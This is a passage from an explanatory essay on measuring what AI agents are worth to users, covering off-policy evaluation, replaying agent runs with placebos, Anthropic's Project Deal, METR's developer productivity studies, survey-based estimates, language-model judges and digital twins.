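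Suppose an agent decides whether to haggle over 1,000 renewal bills, half of them large and half small. It haggles over large bills with probability 0.8 and small ones with probability 0.2. It gets $50 off each of 400 large bills and $10 off each of 100 small ones. The plain average for these 500 bills is $42, which is too high as an estimate for a policy of always haggling, because most of the 500 are large. With the weights, each large bill counts 1.25 times and each small one five times:

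(400 × 50 × 1.25 + 100 × 10 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = $30

This is correct if haggling over the other 500 bills would have saved similar amounts, which is a safe assumption when the agent chose at random with the stated probabilities. The formula also assumes that haggling over one bill doesn't affect the next.

The choice of probabilities makes a large difference to how much data the company needs. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a service that could recommend any of 10,000 items, and used its logs to evaluate a policy that picks among the best ten. Logging 1,000 random choices among the ten items that looked best according to rough estimates gave as accurate an answer as logging 100,000 random choices among all 10,000. Limiting the choices to sensible options also gives users fewer recommendations they don't want.

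### What fails if the agent never randomizes

If the agent always haggles over large bills and never over small ones, its log has no results from haggling over small bills for the formula to weight. The formula then gives $25 (500 × 50 ÷ 1,000) instead of $30, and more data won't correct the error. Douglas and colleagues show that the missing amount is the value of the actions that the new policy would take but the old one never took, which here is $10 on half of the bills. Very small probabilities cause a similar problem, because an action logged with probability 0.001 counts a thousand times, so one lucky result can dominate the estimate.

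The randomness in a language model's wording is a poor substitute for deliberate randomization, because an agent might phrase its search in ten different ways and buy the same flight each time. The company also may not know the model's probabilities. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that these are often unavailable, for instance because another company runs the model or someone has deleted the old version. It is safer for the company to choose at random between options it considers about equally good and record the probabilities it used.

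### Why one person's log is not enough

Inverse propensity weighting relies on errors cancelling over many decisions. Suppose haggling always saves exactly $30, and the agent haggles with probability 0.2. Each decision then enters the average as either $150 or zero. Over 10,000 decisions, the standard error is 60 cents. Over ten of Ana's decisions, it is $19, and there is an 11% chance that the agent never haggled for her, which would make the estimate zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of decisions removes much of this error, but the estimate would still depend on about two haggled bills.

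In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied such methods to a chatbot that gave seven students advice based on data from their wearable devices. The students rated 280 of its replies. The researchers wanted to know whether the chatbot should always use a tool, such as a web search or a program that analyses the data. They had no record of the probabilities with which the chatbot had chosen its actions, so they fitted a model to estimate them.

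Always using a tool scored highest overall, at 0.30 compared with 0.04 for never using one, but the 95% intervals overlapped. It did slightly worse than never using tools on both separate measures, user satisfaction and an objective score. It scored higher only when Ozolcer and Bae combined the measures with weights that depended on how well each student understood health information. They also report that heavy tool use harmed students who understood health information less well but were confident in their own abilities. The seven students were split into four subgroups, so that finding could rest on one or two people.

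In a task with many steps, a run's weight is the product of the weights for each step. Suppose a new agent would always take the 20 steps in a logged run, and the old agent took each of them with probability 0.5. The run then gets a weight of about a million (2²⁰), but the old agent produces such a run only about once in a million tries. With real agents, Liu and colleagues found that the weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The basic method tended to rank agents backwards, with an average correlation of −0.61 with the true ranking, where +1 would be perfect.

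Liu and colleagues instead train a model on the old records to predict how a website or other environment would respond to each action. The new agent then acts in this simulated environment. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of +0.82 with the true ones. But most of the tests ranked only five versions of one agent, which differed in how often they acted at random. A correct ranking also doesn't show how much better one agent is than another, which Ana would need to know before paying for an upgrade.

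### Running the agent again

Replay means restoring an agent's run to an earlier point, changing something and letting it run again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program for finding which step caused a failure. It can make the agent repeat a decision, force a different action, alter what a website or tool returned, edit the earlier messages, or swap in another model from that point on. Because the agent is partly random, the program runs it forward many times and compares how often the outcome is bad with and without the change.

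Rerunning the agent from one step also repeats all the later steps, which can make a harmless step look like the cause of an error. Suppose Ana's agent checks her calendar, chooses a flight and pays for it, and the flight turns out to be on the wrong day. When the agent chooses flights, it gets the day wrong 30% of the time. If we rerun it from the calendar check, the booking is wrong in 30% of the reruns, so repeating that check seems to prevent 70% of the errors. But this is only because the agent also chooses the flight again. If we rerun it from the choice of flight, the booking is again wrong 30% of the time. If we rerun it from the payment, the booking is always wrong, since the agent has already chosen the flight. Shah therefore attributes the error to the latest step at which deciding again still makes a reliable difference, which here is the choice of flight.

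Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose a booking fails only if the agent misreads the date and skips the confirmation page, and the agent makes each mistake 30% of the time when it repeats that step. Repeating both steps lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Repeating either one alone lowers it to 30%, so each step seems responsible for 70 points. Together that makes 140, more than the 91-point drop from repeating both. A Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each step's effect over both orders of repeating them. Whichever step is repeated first removes 70 points and the other removes 21, so each gets 45.5. Shah's program gave 44 and 45 points on an artificial test case with the same 91-point total. The published tests use only artificial cases, in which the right answer is known in advance.

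### The same run or a new one

A rerun with fresh random draws shows what the agent tends to do after a change. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from a true counterfactual, which shows how the same run would have gone if one thing had been different. To show that, the rerun has to reuse the original random draws.

One way to rerun a model with the same randomness is to have it add a random number to its score for each possible next word and choose the word with the highest total. Engineers can store these random numbers and reuse them after a change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two possible words, A and B. The model gave A a probability of 60% and chose it. If a change raises that probability to 70%, a fresh draw would still produce B 30% of the time, even though the change made B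 less likely. With the original random numbers, the model is certain to choose A again.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same random numbers for two different models, which removes some of the chance differences between them. Shah thinks this is hard to do for agents because two runs soon contain different text.

A randomized trial can't show how each person's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it. Engineers can settle the equivalent question for a language model because they decide how it uses its random numbers. But they don't control the shops and people the agent deals with, and they may not be able to repeat the agent's own part exactly. When a model runs on a shared server, its output can vary with the number of requests the server is handling, even with the randomness turned off.

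### A placebo for reruns

An agent may do better on a second try because of luck rather than the change being tested. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this in a test of whether AI models can repair another agent's mistakes. The failed runs took place in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, corrected stock records and emailed customers. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. Five times, the software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. As a placebo, it does the same five more times with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

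Canale and Soulis selected runs in which the agent had failed repeatedly. When they picked a random step and repeated the agent's own action as a placebo, the agent still completed the task 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, they would have credited those recoveries to whatever they had changed.

In one run, the agent failed because it had not sent a customer the right email. Several models proposed a corrected email. The agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five in the placebo, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then never succeeded, compared with three times out of five in the placebo, a drop of 60 percentage points.

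Five continuations are too few for a precise answer about one run. If an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate over five continuations has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Averages over the 62 failed runs are more reliable. The best of the 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. However, chance could explain the differences between the models.

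A successful repair also doesn't identify a unique cause. If an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed. Canale and Soulis count both corrections as valid, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the failure. If Ana and the company are arguing about whose mistake cost her money, they still have to decide which step matters.

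The same method would work for Ana's purchases. Suppose her agent booked a hotel for $450. In reruns, it finds rooms for $415 on average with the original search tool and $410 with a different one. The new tool therefore saves only $5. Comparing its average with the original booking would suggest a saving of $40, but $35 of that is because the agent was unlucky the first time.

### When reruns drift apart

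ReplayRCA works because its simulated shop can be fully restored. Before each test, the software repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every response is identical to the original. A live website may respond differently when the same actions are repeated.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to build pairs of comparable runs on live websites with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. They removed the agent's first action from its list of options and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time. The pages reached in the two runs were also quite different, with a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means that both pages use the same words. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

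Some of this divergence was inevitable, since the agent had to do something different at the first step. In 38% of cases it invented an action that was not on the page, which a stronger agent might do less often. The study reports no placebo reruns, so it is unclear how much the runs would have diverged with nothing removed.

Divergence is a serious problem for comparing runs step by step, but less so for comparing their results. Two runs can visit different pages and end with the same ticket, and Ana cares mainly about the ticket. The harder problem is that a rerun may visit a page the original run never opened. If the log contains only the original pages, the software has to either fetch the new page at today's prices or make one up.

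Many actions also cannot be repeated safely. Rerunning a flight purchase would buy a second ticket, so Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools and leave real ones with lasting effects out of scope. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add that an agent's message history is not enough to restore its situation. Engineers also need a saved copy of the environment and the random seeds, which are the starting values a computer uses to generate random numbers. A company that wants to rerun its agents must therefore start saving these things, along with the model itself, before anything goes wrong.

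### Four copies of one market

In Anthropic's Project Deal, researchers reran a whole market in which agents bought and sold on behalf of staff. Claude first interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then traded with no further human involvement.

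Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged actual goods based on its deals. Participants learned which one was real only after completing a survey about the results of all four.

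Anthropic compared the same people across the two mixed markets and estimates that they made 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku. The price advantages reported earlier, $2.68 an item for sellers with Opus and $2.45 for buyers, come from comparing the same items across markets. These advantages are considerable relative to the median price of $12 and unlikely to be due to chance. But Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities. Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but chance could explain that gap.

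The participants' own opinions were less clear. Of the 28 survey respondents who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. If people had no preference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time, so the survey doesn't establish whether people preferred their Opus results. If the true share preferring Opus were 61%, as in this sample, the survey would have needed about 170 such respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

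### What the four markets reveal about one participant

For those 28 people, the experiment came unusually close to showing both potential outcomes. Each person took part once with each agent, with the same belongings and instructions, and nothing carried over between the two because the markets were separate.

Each person had only one run with each agent in the mixed markets. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller had Opus and $38 when the seller had Haiku. Some of that $27 gap may be luck, since the agents might have agreed on different prices if they had haggled again. The two all-Opus markets can serve as a placebo test, because the seller had the same model in both. If the bicycle sold for $65 in one and $40 in the other, the $27 gap would be weak evidence that the choice of agent mattered. To estimate the effect for this one seller, Anthropic would have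 to run the mixed market many more times, which is possible because agents do the haggling instead of people.

Other participants' agents also changed between the mixed markets, so a seller who had Haiku in one and Opus in the other may also have faced stronger or weaker buyers. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although these averages cover different items. To isolate the effect of one person's agent, the researchers would have to change only that person's model.

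Because everyone had an agent, the experiment can't show whether the bicycle's owner would have tried to sell it without one. People also ranked their results before they exchanged anything. One participant later discovered that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

### What nobody can restore

Anthropic could restart its market because every buyer and seller was software with fixed instructions. Ana's agent deals mostly with people and companies that nobody can reset. Suppose it asks her landlord for a lower rent, and he refuses. Engineers can have the agent write a hundred different emails, but the landlord answered only one. They could use a language model to play the landlord, but they would be measuring how well the agent negotiates with that model. The real landlord might have refused every request because his mortgage had gone up, information that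 neither the agent nor the model would have.

Prices that shops display are easier to save. The log can show that a $215 flight was available when the agent paid $240, but not what an airline would have charged if the agent had waited a week, or whether a hotel would have offered a discount if the agent had asked.

The user is the hardest part to restore. Replay is well suited to comparing agents, because a rerun can replace Ana's agent with an older one. But to compare the agent with no agent, someone has to supply what Ana would have done herself, which the agent's log doesn't contain. She might have found the $215 flight, paid $300 after putting it off for a week, or stayed at home. If she had stayed at home, she would also have skipped the hotel and the restaurants, and might have spent the weekend painting her kitchen.

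## Asking the user or a language model what would have happened

The agent's log doesn't show what Ana would have booked for herself, but she may have a good idea. The simplest way to estimate what she would have done is to ask her, or to ask a language model given her records.

Ana knows things that no log contains, such as that she never flies before nine, that she dreads phoning her insurer, and that she was about to cancel a magazine subscription when the agent did it for her. The agent can also harm her in ways the company can't measure, such as by making her worry about what it might do next. If the outcome is peace of mind, only she can report it. She can also cancel the agent if she judges that it isn't worth keeping, so an economist might take each renewal as evidence that the agent is worth at least its price to her.

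A language model lacks most of this private knowledge. But it can read a year of emails, bookings and payments in minutes, and a company can give it the same instructions for every user.

Whether it comes from the user or a language model, the answer is an estimate that nobody can check for one person. Researchers can check such estimates for a group by running a randomized experiment, asking the participants what effect the treatment had on them, and comparing their average answer with the measured average effect.

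### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR made this comparison in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on large, public software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then but are now old. They recorded their screens, reported their own working times and earned $150 an hour.

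They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Beforehand, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 40% longer. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, 39% among the 34 economists and 38% among the 54 machine learning experts.

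These figures imply a large error in estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. At a 19% slowdown, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it. Someone who believes AI cut the time by 20% thinks the task would have taken 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8), almost 50% more than the true figure.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. But the effect of AI is the difference between two times, and a modest error in either forecast can make a loss look like a gain. The forecasts also improved the analysis. On a simple average, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, according to the forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

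The screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the result and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. The researchers warn against applying the result to other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code.

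The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, and METR's later trial pointed towards a speedup. Developers may have kept misjudging the tools' effect after the slowdown ended, but nobody has tested this well. METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure. The developers gave one overall estimate at the end, so the trial doesn't show how well they could have judged a single task just after finishing it.

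### What people go by instead

Economists found a similar problem in job training. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' opinions of an American training programme with its effects, which they estimated from a randomized experiment. The opinions were unrelated to the effects. Participants thought better of the programme if they had received more help from it, were doing well afterwards, or were doing better than before they joined.

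This comparison is less firm than METR's because it concerns differences between people, and nobody can observe individual effects. Smith and colleagues had to estimate those effects from subgroups, or by assuming that the training didn't change how participants ranked against one another. But a habit of comparing the present with the past would explain the result, and the same habit could easily mislead Ana.

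McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, asked winners and losers of a business plan competition how likely they would be to run a firm if the result had gone the other way, and what its staff and sales would be. Winners had received $50,000 on average. Losers estimated fairly accurately how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, but the true effect was close to the maximum possible, so they had little room to overestimate it. They greatly overestimated how much winning would have helped their firms grow, and the winners overestimated both effects. The answers also did not show which groups had gained most. A company that asks users how much its agent has saved them, and then markets it to people like those who gave the highest answers, may therefore be choosing the wrong people.

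The wording of the question can reduce some errors. Graham and Coppock (2021) studied surveys that ask people how much a piece of information changed their opinion, and found that people exaggerated the change much less if they first had to state their current opinion. They also propose asking what the person's opinion would have been without the information, and subtracting that from the current opinion. Ana could likewise report how many hours she spent on paperwork this week, and then how many she would have spent without the agent. Giving two numbers makes it harder for her to rely on a general impression that things are going well. But it doesn't give her knowledge she lacks. McKenzie's questions already took this form, and the answers were still too optimistic.

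### How much value workers think AI adds

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, about newer AI tools. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work was because of AI, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the figure for value to be lower than the figure for speed, partly because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less.

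Two of the questions about value should have produced matching answers. One asked how long respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and the other asked what fraction of that value they could have delivered without it. Someone who would have needed two months should answer "half" to the second. The answers differed noticeably, so at least one set must be wrong.

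METR then looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. Two others said their agents did things that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity or speed than in value. The last two provided too little information to judge. METR confirmed none of the seven claims, but these were the most extreme answers in the survey, and the typical answer may be closer to the truth.

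METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they know about the early-2025 trial, or they may give that trial too much weight, or they may do different work. Another weakness is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

### Paying for an agent and going on using it

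People's willingness to give up salary for AI tools might be better evidence than their claims about their productivity. METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would sacrifice to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence. It had to use Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employers also receive most of the value of their employees' extra output, and respondents didn't have to give up any money. METR suggests that a future survey should actually take the tools away from some respondents for a month, so that careless answers would have consequences.

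Real payments avoid that last problem, but they still depend on what the user believes. If Ana thinks her agent saves her $50 a month, she will gladly pay $20 for it, even if it saves her nothing. She will cancel only if she notices, and the people with the weaker agent in Project Deal did not clearly notice that their deals were worse. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial tended to keep using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down on average. They may have had good reason to, since some found that working with AI took less effort. Their continued use could be good evidence that they liked the tool but weak evidence about whether it saved them time.

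People may also use a product more as they come to enjoy it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

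In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. But people with the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their mood immediately after each conversation was about 2.5 points better, but this advantage shrank too. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. For emotional health, the 95% interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any effect was very small.

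About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions caused one additional case of this for every 23 people who used them. A company that treated growing attachment as evidence of benefit would have counted these people as successes. Like PULSE, the trial only compared versions of a chatbot with each other.

### Feeling helped by advice

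Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, show how easily users' reports can look like evidence of a benefit. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 60% said the same, because the chatbot gave advice about hobbies too.

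Participants also rated whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and their well-being had improved more since the start. The control group showed the same pattern, and its ratings were just as high. If the study had included only people with problems to discuss, the results would have looked like good evidence that AI advice on personal matters works.

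The well-being measurements are consistent with this. Right after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, or that some participants said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't rule out that both kinds of conversation helped.

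The trial also shows why one person's bad experience is hard to interpret. In every group, around 6% to 8% of participants had notably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. People who discussed their hobbies became depressed about as often as people who got advice, so someone who became depressed after asking a chatbot about their marriage can't conclude from that alone that its advice was the cause. But similar rates don't prove that the advice harmed nobody.

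### A language model as the judge

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR published a test of whether a language model could estimate the missing case from records of people's work. She used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven METR staff members worked with the coding agent Claude Code. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o shortens each transcript by summarizing what the agent did, but keeps all changes to the code.
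2. GPT-5 reads the shortened transcript and decides which of the user's requests succeeded. It treats a request as successful if the user approves the result or moves on without complaint.
3. GPT-5 estimates how long an experienced engineer who knows the project would have needed to produce the successful work without AI. It counts failed and abandoned work as zero, along with tasks that exist only because of the agent, such as setting it up.
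4. A program estimates how long the person actually worked by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If they were using several agents at once, it counts each period only once.

The time savings factor is GPT-5's estimate of how long the results would have taken without AI, divided by the staff member's working time, which is inferred from when they typed messages. For example, if someone typed messages in 18 ten-minute periods, they are counted as working for three hours, and an estimate of 12 hours without AI gives a factor of 4. The factors for the seven staff members ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor usually had more than two main agents running at once.

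Deng checked the model against 34 human estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated times for eight transcripts from the results alone. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger misses. The correlation between the two was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so the model was good at telling large jobs from small ones. But nobody had timed the 34 tasks being done without AI, so the check only shows how well the model agrees with people's estimates, which METR's trial had already shown can be badly wrong.

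An error of two or three times can change whether the agent appears to have helped or harmed on a single task. Suppose Ana spends 30 minutes on a tax form with her agent, and the model estimates that she would have needed 45 minutes alone. If the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, she would have needed between 22.5 and 90 minutes alone, so the agent could have slowed her down by up to 7.5 minutes or saved her up to an hour. Such errors would largely cancel over hundreds of tasks if the model's estimates were too high as often as too low. In most of the 34 cases, however, its estimate was higher than the human one.

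Deng gives several reasons for this. The model tends to count a task as successful when the user just closed the program. It processes each transcript separately, so it may count work that the user later undid or had to repeat. Its estimates are also based on a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff specialize and would often be faster. When she asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their day's work, all gave lower figures than the model's, and most of their figures fell below its 90% interval. The ten-minute periods may also contribute, because someone who spends fifteen minutes reading the agent's code without typing could be credited with no working time for it.

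She therefore calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made each person. It is an upper bound because the model's estimates run high, and because people use AI for tasks it is good at and for some they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive over the day. The bound is soft because the true figure could be higher, for instance if the person gained a lot from AI tools that the transcripts don't cover.

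Epoch AI, a research organization, applied a similar method in 2026 to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models from different companies read the code changes and estimated how long one engineer would have needed to write each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the core contributors produced code estimated to take one engineer more than 24 hours to write without AI, up from 2% a year earlier.

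The three models ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If an engineer spent two hours on a change with AI, one model could put the time without AI at 1.6 hours and another at 4. AI would have either wasted 24 minutes or saved two hours. Agreement on the ranking doesn't show which estimate is right, and all three models could share the same error. For example, they might mistake long code for difficult code, although Epoch AI's instructions warn against it. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved.

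### Simulating Ana

A company could ask a model to imitate Ana instead of asking it about a typical engineer or traveller. The company would give the model her past answers, messages or purchases and ask what she would have done without her agent. Researchers call this kind of simulation a digital twin. A good one could take her place when engineers rerun the agent's work.

Language models are fairly good at predicting how groups respond. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys 84% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. On average, about 6% of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) cites a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues that forecast 469 effects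 from 70 national survey experiments. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects but overstated their size.

The first results for individuals also looked good. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulations of about 1,000 people. Because people don't always answer a question the same way twice, the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency over two weeks. A score of 1 means the simulation matches a person's answers as well as the person's own repeat answers do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that interview-based simulations scored 0.83 on a large American social survey. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports a score of 0.88 for simulations based on people's answers to over 500 questions.

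These scores are less impressive next to simpler methods. In the interview study, simulations that used only demographic traits scored 0.74. Scores for economic games, which are closer to the decisions an agent makes, were only 0.66. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies, which the people the twins simulate also completed. An accuracy of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.9 means that the twin was off by a tenth of the scale on average. The correlation measures how well the twins predicted who would give higher answers than others.

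| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from a language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic traits only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy compared with demographic traits alone. They helped somewhat more in telling people apart, but the correlation was still low, at 0.197. Even for groups, the twins' average answer was typically off by 0.35 standard deviations.

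Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can seem accurate without capturing much about the person. Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer is 60, and Ana's is 70. Predicting 60 for everyone misses Ana's answer by only 10 points, but it contains no information about her. They therefore tested how well models predict each person's distance from the average. In four datasets, the predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these distances. Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than the language model in all four.

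Inconsistency in people's answers explains only part of this failure. When the same people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, roughly 61% of the variation in how far their answers were from the average was stable. Most of this stable part consisted of individual reactions to particular questions. People's own earlier answers captured 58% of it, while the models captured about 10%. Training two of the models on human answers reduced the share they captured.

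Better methods may make these predictions more accurate. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised the share of exactly correct answers from about 57% to 62% by selecting the parts of a person's history relevant to each question. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) again found that most predictions of personality stayed close to the population average or the model's default.

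All these tests compare a twin's answers with a person's answers. To judge an agent, we need the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and a twin that predicts answers well may estimate that difference badly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that models with similar errors in predicting individuals' answers could differ greatly in their errors when estimating a treatment's average effect. When the researchers chose the instructions that best fitted individuals' answers, their estimates of the effect more often got worse.

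Twins also err in ways that would distort the comparison. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to be better informed and more rational than the people they imitated. Ana's twin might compare every fare and choose the one at $215, so the agent that bought her $240 flight would appear to have cost her $25. But if the real Ana would have put off booking and paid $300, the agent saved her $60. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, so errors might be larger for some of the users a bad agent could hurt most.

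A company could test Ana's twin on weeks when she works without her agent, because her behaviour without it is then on record. Suppose it does this with her twenty-week trial. For the weeks without the agent, the twin predicts an average of 12 hours of paperwork, but she spends 10. For the weeks with the agent, the twin predicts that she would have needed 12.5 hours alone, and she spends 8.5. The difference suggests that the agent saves her 4 hours a week, but subtracting the twin's average overestimate of 2 hours reduces the estimated saving to 2 hours.

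Without the twin, the trial gave a saving of 1.5 hours (10 − 8.5). The extra half hour comes from the twin's prediction that the weeks with the agent happened to be busier. The company can judge whether to trust that prediction by checking whether, among the weeks without the agent, the twin predicted more hours for those when Ana spent longer on her paperwork.

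## Which alternative counts, and when a worse result is a harm

Even a perfect simulation of Ana would leave a choice open, because someone has to decide which alternative to simulate. Suppose we knew exactly what her year would have cost under several arrangements, including fees:

| Who handles Ana's affairs | Spending | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her agent (what happened) | $9,400 | $240 | $9,640 |
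| Ana alone | $9,900 | $0 | $9,900 |
| A stronger agent | $9,000 | $480 | $9,480 |
| Her sister, as a favour | $8,900 | $0 | $8,900 |
| A paid assistant | $8,900 | $1,500 | $10,400 |

The agent saved her $260 compared with managing alone and $760 compared with a paid assistant, but it cost her $160 compared with the stronger agent and $740 compared with her sister's help. All four figures are correct, and which one matters depends on why she is asking. If she is deciding whether to cancel, she should compare the agent with what she would actually do without it, so her sister counts only if she would agree to help. If she is choosing between products, the relevant figure is the $160 difference between the two agents.

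No single baseline works for every purpose. Almost any agent looks good compared with nothing and bad compared with the best one on the market. In Project Deal, the same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when the seller had Opus and $35 when the seller had Haiku. An owner who would otherwise have left it in a drawer might be glad of the $35, even though Opus got $30 more. A deal can be fair to both sides and still be worse than the one a stronger agent would have made. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on Anthropic's seven-point scale, where 4 means fair to both sides.

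### Three measures of the same working day

People who have AI also do different work, so the baseline has to include a list of tasks. In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift that treat this list differently. In its example, a software engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer completes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. With the day still split equally, the engineer completes four documents and eight pull requests.

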